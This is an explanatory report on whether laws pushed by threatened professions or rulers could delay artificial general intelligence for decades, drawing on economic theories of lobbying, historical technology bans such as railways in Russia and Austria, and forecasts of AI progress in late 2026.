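# Whether legal prohibition could delay artificial general intelligence for decades

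## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one, and it would compete with lawyers, programmers, doctors, civil servants and many others for their jobs. Some writers expect people with much to lose to lobby for laws that would delay AGI for a long time. Others think such laws would not pass, or would pass and then fail because of evasion, foreign competition or repeal.

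The strongest version of the claim is that those who stand to lose from AGI will see the threat in time to act and will secure laws that forbid it. They include professions and office-holders with money, organisation and experience with legislation. The laws would then hold for twenty years or more, even though engineers could have built AGI much sooner.

There is some reason to think a legal ban could delay artificial general intelligence for decades. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), so governments could put pressure on those companies. Innovation also needs capital, the rule of law and some prospect of profit. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay sceptical of dramatic AI futures, concludes that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily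 than they can stop its spread once it exists.

### Building AGI and using it

Delay is the number of years between when something would have happened without the law and when it happens with it. A law could delay the arrival of AGI, when someone somewhere finishes a working system, or its wide use. A development ban affects arrival by forbidding anyone to train or build systems above some limit. A deployment ban affects wide use by forbidding anyone to sell or use a system, either in general or for particular work.

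A law can delay the use of AGI in a profession for decades without delaying the arrival of AGI. Suppose a company finishes an AGI in 2028, in a country where only a human physician may diagnose or prescribe. The system can do a physician's work from its first day, and hospitals would adopt it at once if the law allowed. If the legislature keeps the rule until 2058, patients wait thirty years. But the company still trained its system on schedule, and banks, laboratories and armies have been using it since 2028.

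A deployment ban could still slow AGI development indirectly by shrinking the revenue that pays for training. The size of the effect depends on how much of the market the ban closes. Aguirre estimates that AI companies are pursuing a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion of yearly output. Losing the fees from one profession would hardly deter investors who expect revenue on that scale, but losing most office work might.

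The length of a ban can differ from the delay it causes. Suppose a development ban runs from 2028 to 2048 in a world that would otherwise have had AGI in 2029. If all progress stops and then resumes where it left off, AGI arrives in 2049 and the delay is twenty years. If a foreign laboratory builds AGI in 2035, the delay is six years. If AGI would not have arrived before 2060 even without a ban, the same ban may delay it by much less than twenty years, because researchers could spend the ban doing permitted work that brings AGI closer.

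Geography divides the claim again, which makes four versions.

| Version | What decades of delay would require |
|---|---|
| Development ban in one country | Nobody elsewhere builds AGI in the meantime |
| Development ban worldwide | Every country able to train such a system joins, stays in and cannot cheat unnoticed |
| Deployment ban in one country | Courts and regulators enforce it at home, and voters put up with lacking what foreigners have |
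| Deployment ban worldwide | Most countries keep similar rules, by treaty or because each protects its own professions |

Part of a worldwide deployment ban, which seems the most extreme of the four, could come about without any treaty. Many countries reserve medicine and law for qualified people, and if each kept its rule, the combined effect in those occupations would resemble a global ban. A development ban could not become worldwide in this way, because any one capable country that stayed out could defeat it.

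### What counts as a prohibition

A prohibition makes an activity unlawful, whatever precautions people take. It may be permanent or a moratorium, which ends on a set date or when some condition is met. Licensing allows the activity to those who meet a standard, and it amounts to prohibition only if the regulator sets a standard nobody can meet or never issues a licence. Under liability, a developer needs no permission but must pay for the harm it causes, which can deter a cautious firm without deterring a reckless or well-insured one.

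Real proposals mix these. Aguirre wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, which amount to a prohibition above the cap, along with strict liability for the most dangerous systems and tiered regulation for the rest. A bill before the US Congress combines a permanent ban, a temporary halt and government authorisation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

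Slow adoption is separate from prohibition because no law causes it. Firms take years to reorganise work around a new tool, customers distrust it, and managers wait for somebody else to go first. If the economy has little AGI in it in 2045, people will be tempted to credit or blame the law for all of the delay, though part of it would have happened anyway. Stigma also makes the law's effect hard to isolate. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an essay written for a forecasting competition, predicts that government regulation will delay research only weakly and puts more weight on moral disapproval. A researcher who leaves the field out of shame slows AGI without any prohibition, as does a company that voluntarily pauses training.

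### The five steps

The claim is about incumbents, meaning people, firms, professions and office-holders whose income or power depends on current arrangements. Five things have to happen for their resistance to delay artificial general intelligence by decades.

1. **Losers organise.** Enough of those who would lose must see the threat, agree on what they want and pay the costs of campaigning for it.
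2. **They obtain a law.** A legislature or regulator must adopt a real prohibition, over the objections of AI companies and of everyone who expects to gain.
3. **The law binds.** Its definitions must catch the systems that matter, and the authorities must be able to detect and punish evasion.
4. **Rivals do not undo it.** Other countries must not build AGI themselves, or must not gain so much from it that the banning country gives way.
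5. **It lasts.** The prohibition must survive elections, lawsuits, lobbying and the growing value of what it forbids.

Because every step is necessary, the probability of the whole is the product of the five, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each step has a 50 per cent chance, P is about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, P is about 33 per cent, and the steps would have to average roughly 87 per cent for the whole claim to be as likely as not. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the actual odds. They can also mislead if the steps are treated as independent. A coalition strong enough to win a ban is probably strong enough to defend it for a while, so p₅ may be higher than it would seem on its own.

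The claim's weakest point depends on the kind of ban. The success of a development ban in one country depends on what rival countries do. With a worldwide ban, most of that difficulty shifts to getting the law adopted, since the rivals must agree to it. A national deployment ban is far less vulnerable to what happens abroad, because a foreign hospital with an AGI does not treat many domestic patients. The hardest part of that ban is probably keeping it in place.

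The chain could also start with frightened voters instead of threatened professions. *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, another contest essay, describes a scenario in which an AI system of intermediate ability causes a notorious mishap, and public anger leads to regulation that sets AGI back "a few decades at least". The last three steps of the chain are just as hard in this version.

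### Where AI stood in late 2026

A ban on developing AGI must take effect before AGI arrives, whereas a ban on using it can come years afterward. The time left to enact a development ban therefore depends on how close AGI is, and in November 2026 informed people disagreed about that more sharply than usual.

The case for "very close" rests largely on one document. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers into the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders cannot properly check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the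 evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Forecasters still revised their estimates. The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an AI that outperforms human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Its members put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The newsletter writer thezvi reports these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* but finds them somewhat too fast, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

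Evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic. Agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still describes humans as central to the process. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment, and models did badly on some of them. For example, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI systems to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening.

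Some prominent people think the question is already out of date. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. Neither gave a definition or a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that no generally accepted test exists. On 20 November an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, produced together with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in most cognitive domains, was here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still could not drive in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026).

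Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Aguirre reserves the term for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above top human level. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* requires only that a system match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" there. The model produced a clever piece of original research in entrepreneurship, but the paper grew to 182 pages because the model never cut anything. Legislators have to settle on a definition. Sanders and Casar's summary of their congressional bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word "superintelligence" to systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would make the bill a ban on AGI as well.

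The definition of AGI affects whether the claim can be true. If Huang is right, it is too late for any law to delay AGI's arrival, and only the versions of the claim about deployment could still hold. If the AI Futures Project is right, a development ban would have to pass and take effect within perhaps a year. Naam's view leaves more time, but it also poses a problem for the claim, because people whose jobs look safe have little reason to organise. Incumbents feel their losses mostly after a system is in use, so their pressure seems more likely to produce deployment bans than development bans.

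### Predicting a ban and wanting one

Three camps have formed around these questions. The first expects protectionism or public backlash to slow AI. It includes the two contest essays and the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that existing law already shuts AI out of much of the economy. The second expects AI's economic and military value to overwhelm resistance. It argues that nearly everyone gains something from AI, that technology companies need to win over only one veto point (a body that can block a law on its own), and that no American government will want to hand the lead to China. The third wants a ban because it regards AGI as too dangerous to build, regardless of its effect on wages.

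The first two camps are making predictions and the third is making a recommendation, but people often confuse the two. *The history, epistemology and strategy*, a study of technological restraint, separates the question of whether a technology can be delayed from whether it should be. The distinction matters in reading Aguirre, who argues for closing off AGI and says that governments could do it, but also says that the political and social will is missing, so he isn't predicting that they will. Similarly, an investor could predict decades of prohibition and still oppose it.

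The two positions may concern different laws. A bar association that keeps AI out of courtrooms has protected its members and might seek nothing more. That rule does almost nothing for someone who fears losing control of the AI system, because developers can still train it.

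## How groups that would lose from a technology get it restricted

Legislatures pass laws that keep a cheaper technology out of a profession even when those laws cost the public more than they save the profession, much as city councils once banned machines at the request of guilds. Economists have studied why for about sixty years. Their theories mainly concern the first two of the five steps, in which losers organise and obtain a law.

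Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system could do the work of one million professionals. Each would lose $50,000 a year, or $50 billion in total. Prices would fall, and 330 million residents would each gain $300 a year, or $99 billion in total. Society would be $49 billion a year better off with the system, and if everyone voted purely out of self-interest, the professionals would badly lose a referendum on it. They could still prevail in a legislature, because each professional has about 167 times as much at stake as each resident and therefore more reason to lobby.

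### Why some groups organise and others never do

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a shared interest often won't contribute to pursuing it. If professionals win a ban on a technology that threatens their incomes, all of them benefit, including those who gave nothing to the campaign. One person's dues will almost certainly not decide the result, so a self-interested professional leaves the paying to others, and if everyone reasons this way there is no campaign.

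Write v for what a person stands to lose, c for the cost of contributing, and δ for the amount by which the contribution raises the chance of success. Contributing pays only if

δ × v > c

With dues of $100, joining is worthwhile for a professional only if δ, the amount by which one member's dues raise the chance of the outcome they want, is above 0.2 per cent. For a resident, δ must be above 33 per cent. In a national legislature, $100 does not raise that chance by even 0.2 per cent, so neither joins. A high stake per person is therefore not enough to organise a group of a million people.

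Small groups can overcome the collective action problem. Olson (2008) writes in *collective action*, an encyclopaedia entry on the theory, that a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members and a millionth in a group of a million. Suppose a $50 million campaign were certain to prevent a $50 billion loss. If the loss fell on ten large firms, each would save $5 billion, so any one of them could profitably pay for the whole campaign. If it fell on a million professionals, each would save $50,000, far less than the campaign would cost. Where members differ in size, the largest may pay most of the cost while the rest contribute little, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

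Large groups need what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Trade unions have used the closed shop, which requires workers to join to keep their jobs. Associations of physicians and lawyers use less obvious methods, such as compulsory membership, certification, referrals, insurance and professional journals. A lawyer pays the bar association to practise, and the association can spend part of the money on lobbying.

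Once an organisation like this exists, it can raise money much more easily than consumers can, because each member has more at stake. A levy of $50 per professional is a thousandth of what each stands to lose, and it raises $50 million. Consumers could match that with about 15 cents each, but asking them for the money would cost more than it raised. Olson observed that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for them.

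Olson also thought that organising takes a long time and needs clever leadership. The unemployed are not organised anywhere, since they share no workplace and have no job that a union could make conditional on membership. A profession with a compulsory association can start lobbying as soon as it sees a threat from AI, but workers who lose their jobs before they organise will probably never do so.

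The example also overstates the professionals' advantage by assuming that all the gains are spread thinly over consumers. If five AI companies kept a third of the $99 billion, each would have $6.6 billion a year at stake, and by Olson's reasoning five companies are few enough to act. The professionals would then face opponents at least as well placed to lobby as they are.

### Regulation as a purchase

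Olson explains which groups can lobby, and George Stigler's 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* explains what they get for it. The state can tax, subsidise and forbid, and an industry that wants to use those powers can offer politicians votes and money in return. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted by the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Besides subsidies and fixed prices, industries seek barriers against new entrants and against substitutes for what they sell, and a new technology often brings an established trade both.

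Stigler tested the idea against the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s, when road haulage was taking freight from the railways. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and to set tighter limits where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed directly with lorries.

Dickinson applies the theory to AI and argues that the best-organised group is Big Tech. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. A large AI developer would have little use for a prohibition, but it might welcome costly licensing that smaller rivals could not afford. If Dickinson is right, lobbying may produce many AI laws, very few of which would delay AI.

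In their 1999 paper *Monopoly Rights: A Barrier to Riches*, Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott model why poor countries use inferior methods when better ones are available. In the model, the workers in an industry hold the sole right to supply labour for an existing production process. They use it to keep old methods and generous staffing, and a firm with a better process has to spend heavily to overcome their resistance. Parente and Prescott calculated that abolishing such rights could roughly triple output without any more labour or capital. This result shows only that protection on this scale is possible in theory, but it suggests that a restriction can be enormously wasteful and still survive.

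### Why very costly restrictions are harder to keep

Gary Becker gave a reason to doubt that in his 1983 paper on competition among pressure groups. He modeled politics as a contest in which the people harmed by a restriction oppose it.

Let G be what the protected group gains from the restriction, and L what everyone else loses. The loss exceeds the gain by D, the deadweight loss, which is value that nobody receives:

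L = G + D

In the example G is $50 billion, L is $99 billion and D is $49 billion. Each side turns its stake into political pressure. Let e₁ be the pressure the protected group produces per dollar at stake, and e₂ the pressure the public produces. In a simplified version of Becker's model, the restriction survives if

e₁ × G > e₂ × L, or equivalently e₁ / e₂ > 1 + D / G

The left side of the second inequality measures how much better organised the protected group is, and the right side measures how wasteful the restriction is. With the numbers above, the right side is 1.98, so the professionals must be about twice as effective per dollar as the public. That looks easy, given what Olson says about consumers. But a ban gets harder to defend as the technology improves. If the AI system improved until it would save each resident $3,000 a year, while the professionals' stake stayed the same, L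 would rise to $990 billion and the professionals would have to be almost twenty times as effective.

In Becker's full model, each group spends on pressure until another dollar would bring back only a dollar. The deadweight loss grows faster as a restriction tightens, so the public resists harder. Becker still expected some wasteful protection to survive. He expected the successful groups to be small compared with the population that pays for them, because the cost per payer then stays low.

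Becker and Olson disagree mainly about whether a larger loss makes the public better at resisting. A resident losing $3,000 a year still has no reason to send $100 to a consumers' league. But the loss also falls on hospitals, insurers and employers that buy the professionals' services, and many of these are large enough to lobby alone. Politicians can also win votes by promising cheaper services. Becker's result seems about right where large buyers bear much of the cost, but too strong where the cost is spread across households.

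### Why the winners do not buy out the losers

The residents in the example could pay the professionals to accept the technology. Paying each professional $60,000 a year would cost $60 billion a year. Each professional would be $10,000 better off than before, and each resident would still be about $118 ahead. Everyone would do better than under a ban, yet such bargains are uncommon.

One obstacle to compensating an old industry for not blocking a new technology is that the industry can't trust the promise of payment. Comin and Hobijn (2005) explain why in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*. The old industry has the most political power before the new technology arrives, when the firms that would pay the compensation may not exist. A rich backer could borrow the money and pay in advance, but the new firms would have no reason to take over the debt, so nobody would lend. If the old industry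 agrees to be paid later, it loses its influence as the new technology spreads, and the new firms then have no reason to pay. Giving the old industry shares in the new firms would not help much either, because the owners could later dilute them. A court is unlikely to enforce the deal, since the old industry would be taking money in return for not bribing the legislature.

The one difference with AI is that the companies already exist, and some are rich enough to pay professionals in advance. But professionals would want an income for decades, and their power to enforce a promise of one would fade as AI replaced them. A government could put the payments into law, though a later legislature could cut them.

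Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik identified another obstacle in a 1991 paper on resistance to reform, which is that people often do not know beforehand whether they will win or lose. Take a hundred voters and a new technology that would make 60 of them $1,000 richer and 40 of them $500 poorer. The total gain is $40,000, and a majority benefits. Suppose, however, that only 45 of the winners know who they are. The other 55 voters know that 15 of their number will gain and 40 will lose, but not which. Each of the 55 expects

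(15 × $1,000 − 40 × $500) / 55 ≈ −$91

All 55 vote against the technology, which is enough to reject it. If somebody had introduced it without a vote, 60 people would later have voted to keep it.

Banning a technology before it is in use helps the ban last, because people who would gain from the technology without expecting to never find out. Once people have used the technology for a few years, a ban must take away something whose value they know. If those who lost from the technology could count on compensation, voters unsure whether they would gain or lose could accept the gamble of allowing it.

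Vested interests can also block a technology through ordinary voting, without any lobby. Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull modelled this in 1996. In Comin and Hobijn's summary of the model, older people have a stake in the old technology and younger people prefer the new one, which does not spread until the young become a majority. Such resistance might last for much of a working life, about as long as the delay this report considers for AGI. It would weaken sooner if young people stopped training for the threatened occupations.

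### A statistical test over two centuries

Most of the evidence for these theories consists of stories about particular inventions. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn looked for broader evidence in a 2009 paper that covers 20 technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001.

They begin with a model in which the old industry can pay legislators to put heavy regulation on its new competitor. Let d be how much more productive the new technology is, a the cost of making the equipment for either technology, τ the cost that regulation adds to the new one, and α a number between 0 and 1 that describes how output responds to more equipment. Buyers choose the new technology despite the regulation if

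d × (a / (a + τ))^α ≥ 1

If regulation doubles the new technology's cost and α is one half, the new technology still wins as long as it is at least 41 per cent more productive than the old one. The old industry would then gain nothing from regulation, so it does not pay for it.

If the new technology is only slightly better, the outcome depends on the price of a legislator. In the 2006 revision of the paper, Comin and Hobijn set the minimum payment, C, at

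C ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

Here b is the value of a period in office, β falls below 1 when voters punish the legislator for the regulation, and S is the cost of getting around courts and other institutions. Democracy lowers β and effective courts raise S, so both make obstruction more expensive. The old industry must also make enough profit to pay for it. Comin and Hobijn point out in a July 2006 draft that an industry of many small competing producers would not make enough, whatever the country's institutions.

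An outright ban does not fit the first condition well. Regulation in the model adds a finite cost, which a productive enough technology can outweigh, but an enforced ban is like an infinite cost. The outcome then depends on the ban's cost to the legislator. The model keeps that cost the same however good the technology is, whereas Becker's argument implies that it should rise as the technology improves.

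The January 2005 version also finds that heavy regulation can last indefinitely if the new technology never becomes good enough for firms to enter the industry despite it, because firms that never enter cannot lobby for repeal. The 2006 revision rules this out by assumption, on the grounds that political barriers have not stopped new technologies forever.

#### How the comparison works

Nobody has two centuries of data on lobbying, so Comin and Hobijn look for indirect evidence of it. They sort technologies by how far each one surpassed its predecessor in roughly its first 30 years. They count the Bessemer process and the telegraph as having no close predecessor. The Bessemer process made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older crucible method took about two weeks to make 50 pounds. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes.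 Steamships count as having a close predecessor, because as late as 1893 they were only about 20 per cent faster than the best sailing ships. Mobile phones do too, because users reported being about a third more productive than with a fixed line. Rail freight has a close predecessor only in countries with usable canals.

If lobbying slows technology, institutions that make lobbying easy should hold back steamships and mobile phones more than they hold back the telegraph, whereas bad government that only hurts business in general should hold back both groups about equally. The test compares the effects on the two groups, controlling for income, schooling, electricity production and the normal path of each technology in each period.

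All four institutions had the predicted effect. The table gives each institution's additional effect on technologies with a close predecessor, with institutions measured five years earlier. The last column uses only changes within each country over time, which is a stricter test.

| Institution | Main estimate | Within countries over time |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, per point on a ten-point scale | +0.13 | +0.05, not significant |
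| Military rule | −1.19 | −0.49, not significant |
| Freedom of the legislature to act, per point on a scale from 0 to 3 | −0.35 | −0.36, significant |
| Effectiveness of the courts, per point on a ten-point scale | +0.09 | Cannot be estimated |

Most of the adoption measures are logarithms, such as the log of telephones per person. On such a measure, a coefficient of −1.19 means that military rule was associated with about 70 per cent less adoption of a technology with a close predecessor, beyond its effect on other technologies. Military regimes make up only about 2 per cent of the country-years, so this estimate depends on a handful of governments. The result for courts is no longer statistically significant after allowing for correlated errors within each country.

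The most robust result is that technology was adopted more slowly where the legislature had more freedom to act, presumably because lobbies had fewer other institutions to win over. A strong, independent legislature is usually considered a democratic virtue, so a country can be well governed in this respect and still be easy to lobby.

Comin and Hobijn conclude that lobbying accounts for 50 per cent of the variation in adoption among technologies with a close predecessor, but it is safer to say only that the effect is large. Their figure compares a "dispersion" of 0.46 with a variance of 0.9, and the ratio gives lobbying's share of the variation only if both numbers are variances. The figure also seems high given that the regression as a whole explains about 24 per cent of the variation across all the technologies, once the normal path of each one is removed.

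Sorting the technologies also involves judgement. Aeroplanes count as close to earlier transport, although they were up to four or five times as fast. Industrial robots, which raised productivity by up to about four times, count as distant from manual labour, partly because they could do new tasks. Comin and Hobijn reran the 2005 analysis leaving out each technology in turn, and the results held up, so it is unlikely that any single doubtful case is responsible for them.

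### Does the test measure delay in years?

Comin and Hobijn's test measures how widely a country used a technology at a given time. Converting a gap in use into years of delay requires knowing how fast use was growing. If telephones per person were growing by 6 per cent a year, a gap of 1.19 in the logarithm would amount to about 20 years. At 12 per cent a year, it would amount to about ten. Comin and Hobijn do not attempt this conversion, and the result would differ for every technology and period.

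Only the two historical cases include delays measured in years. In nineteenth-century China, junk owners and officials who profited from canal traffic opposed the railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and the authorities refused permits or forced builders to use domestic materials. By the end of the century China had 829 kilometres of track, a length that Japan had reached 10 years earlier, Portugal 37 and Spain 45. Those three countries lacked navigable rivers, and their governments helped the railways even though they were undemocratic for much of the period. The estimated delay therefore ranges from 10 to 45 years depending on the country used for comparison, and China differed from all three in many ways besides its canals.

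Telephone use in Japan had caught up with France's by the early 1930s. The military government then restricted foreign investment, partly at the request of domestic manufacturers. The gap reopened and did not close until 1960, nearly three decades later, but that period included the Second World War and Japan's recovery from it.

Long delays are also normal without any ban. The summary of another paper by Comin and Hobijn, reproduced in Glenbrook's *Technology Adoption*, reports that 166 countries adopted technologies an average of 47 years after their invention. Poverty and ordinary slowness could account for much of that lag. Newer technologies have spread faster.

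The sample limits what can be inferred about AGI from the test. All 20 technologies had already been invented and went on to spread widely, so the data include no ban on development and no technology that a government suppressed for good. The only labour-saving technology is the industrial robot, which Comin and Hobijn place in the group where they expect no effective lobbying. Their results therefore concern firms protecting sales and provide almost no evidence about workers protecting jobs. The test also leaves out the political replacement effect, which is a ruler's incentive to block a technology that makes them more likely to lose power.

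If the model carries over to AGI, timing matters there too. An early system that is expensive and often makes mistakes would be only slightly better than a professional, so regulation that added to its cost could keep it off the market. A system that did the same work for a hundredth of the price could remain competitive despite almost any such added cost, so its opponents would need an outright prohibition.

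## When governments themselves have reason to block a technology

A government can also restrict a technology for its own reasons, even if no industry asks it to. In the early nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway because he feared it would bring revolution. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) calls this motive the political replacement effect.

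### Losing income and losing power

A new technology can create economic losers, who lose income, and political losers, who lose power. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that political losers are the more serious obstacle.

Suppose a landowning class controls the government and expects factories to reduce the value of its land. If the class will still control the government afterwards, it can tax the factories and end up richer, so it has no reason to stop them. If it will lose control because of the factories, it can't collect the tax, and it can't rely on a promise of compensation for the same reason that an old industry can't.

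People who lose income to a technology but have little power may resist it and fail to stop it. Acemoglu (2025) recalls in *Nobel Lecture* that Britain's handloom weavers were well organised for their time, but the government still crushed their revolt against textile machines.

The argument assumes that powerful groups can tax the gains from a technology. Acemoglu accepts that where they can't, they may block the technology just to protect their incomes. Professional associations are in this position with AI. A bar association can lobby for a rule that keeps AI out of court, but it can't tax AI companies, so it has no way to let AI in and take a share of the gains.

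### What the ruler compares

The model has a ruler, a population of citizens and a supply of people who would like to replace the ruler. In the 2002 draft, Acemoglu and Robinson give the order of events in each period:

1. The ruler allows or blocks a new technology, which costs nothing and multiplies output by α.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be for the citizens to replace the ruler.
3. The citizens keep the ruler or bring in a new one.
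4. A new ruler decides whether to adopt the technology, and always does.
5. Whoever is in power taxes the citizens as heavily as possible without driving them into untaxed work.

Blocking the technology gives citizens a reason to rebel, since a new ruler would bring them the extra output, α − 1. But it also preserves whatever makes the ruler hard to remove. The average cost of replacing a ruler, as a share of output, is μ for one who allows the technology and γμ for one who blocks it. γ is at least 1, and it is higher the more the technology erodes the ruler's advantage.

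A ruler who allows the technology stays in power with probability ½ + μ. One who blocks it stays with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). The ruler who allows it also has α times as much output to tax, so blocking pays if

½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α(½ + μ)

As long as both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this is the same as

γ > α + (3/2)(α − 1)/μ

In words, a ruler blocks a technology that does a lot of damage to their hold on power and adds little to output.

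Acemoglu and Robinson suggest three ways in which a technology could weaken a ruler's hold on power. It may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched the nineteenth-century middle class. It may cause unrest in unexpected places, so that the ruler no longer knows which regions to garrison. Or the ruler may have gained power by being good at handling conditions that the technology then changes.

### Why rulers of middling security block most

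The effect of political competition is less obvious. The table assumes, using invented values, that the technology raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and that blocking it doubles the average cost of removing the ruler (γ = 2). μ is low when competition for power is fierce and high when the ruler is entrenched.

| μ | Chance of keeping power if the ruler allows it | The same chance multiplied by α | Chance of keeping power if the ruler blocks it | Choice |
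|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | Allow |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.66 | 60% | Allow |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 80% | Block |
| 0.3 | 80% | 0.88 | 100% | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | Allow |

When the ruler's advantage, μ, is 0, there is no advantage to protect, and blocking the technology would only annoy the citizens. A ruler with a μ of 0.5 is safe whether or not the technology is adopted, so can allow it and tax the larger output. Rulers between these values have reason to block it because they have an advantage worth protecting and could lose it.

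Rulers are also more likely to block a new technology if they receive income that doesn't grow with it, such as rents from land worked by serfs, and would lose that income if they lost power. They are less likely to block it if the workforce is educated, because education makes the technology more productive.

These rents can also determine how long blocking lasts. Suppose a ruler would allow the technology if not for the rents. Each time the citizens replace a ruler, the new one adopts a new technology and output rises a little. Eventually taxes on output are worth more to a ruler than the rents, and from then on no ruler blocks new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this may take a very long time.

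A threat from abroad makes blocking less attractive, since a backward country is easier to invade. The ruler in the table with μ at 0.2 blocks by a narrow margin when there is no such threat. If a foreign power would successfully invade with a probability of 20 per cent when the ruler blocks the technology and 12 per cent when the ruler allows it, allowing scores 0.77 × 0.88 ≈ 0.68 and blocking scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so the ruler allows it. The ruler with μ at 0.3 would still block, by 0.80 to 0.77.

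### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some countries industrialised earlier than others in the nineteenth century. In the United States, politicians had to compete for a wide electorate, and federal and state governments subsidised railways heavily. British landowners were secure because the House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906 and they gave up power gradually, so they did not resist industry even though it lowered the value of their land.

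Germany at first resisted industrialization, then changed course. Before the revolutions of 1848, the Prussian authorities distrusted railways, and landowners in the east opposed factories because they feared socialism. Landowners and industrialists then formed an alliance, later known as the coalition of iron and rye. The national legislature also protected the landowners, because Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, enough for its conservative elite to block most national laws it disliked. With the landowners secure, industry grew quickly.

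In Russia and Austria-Hungary, rulers were powerful but afraid of being overthrown, and landowners lived off feudal labour. By Acemoglu and Robinson's count, Russia built only one railway line in the thirty-year reign of Nicholas I, whose finance minister complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". After Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II started building railways to catch up with his enemies. Industrial workers later took part in the revolution of 1905, so the rulers' fear of revolution was justified. Austria had no railway until after Emperor Francis died in 1835, and the government did little to promote industry until after the revolution of 1848.

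These cases show that rulers can hold back a useful technology for a couple of decades. The policy changed only after a lost war in Russia and a revolution in Austria. But railways already existed elsewhere, so the two monarchies delayed only their own use of them. The equivalent for AGI would be roughly a national ban on deployment.

The historical reading is also hard to disprove, because nobody measured μ or γ. The Chinese emperors and Ottoman sultans look entrenched, so the theory implies they should have welcomed industry, but they often resisted it. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers may have been secure only as long as nothing changed, or less secure than they looked. Some evidence supports the second reply. Sultan Selim III tried to reform his army and taxes, and his opponents deposed him in 1807. But if the same ruler can be classified as secure or insecure after the fact,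 the theory needs to be tested on other data.

### A test on market reforms

In *Testing the political replacement effect*, Leonida, Maimone Ansaldo Patti and Navarra (2013) looked for the predicted pattern in 102 countries between 1980 and 2005 and reported that the results "strongly support the theory". According to Reason's *Why Economic Backwardness Persists*, governments facing very little or a great deal of political competition tended to free up their economies, while those in between tended not to. Countries at greater risk of international violence also reformed more, as the theory predicts. Education had no strong relationship with reform, a result the theory does not predict.

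This test is only indirect evidence about AGI. Leonida and colleagues studied market reform, using an index of economic freedom that covers things like trade, regulation and the size of government. They did not study whether governments blocked any particular technology. They measured political competition by how democratic each country is, which is a rough guide to how safe its rulers feel, since a dictator who expects a coup soon can get the same score as one who feels secure.

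### Would AGI threaten rulers or strengthen them?

Acemoglu's Nobel lecture compares AI with European colonialism and the spread of industry, two earlier disruptions in which small differences between countries' institutions came to matter a great deal. His main worry about AI is that companies will use it to replace workers even where workers would do the job better. The lecture also contains a simpler version of the ruler's choice, which helps to answer whether rulers would block AGI.

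Let u_C be what the elite gets each year if it resists a technology, u_A what it gets if it allows the technology and stays in power, and u_B what it gets if it allows the technology and loses power. Let p be the probability of losing power, and δ the weight the elite gives to next year compared with this year. Rearranged, Acemoglu's condition for resisting is

δ × p × (u_A − u_B) > u_A − u_C

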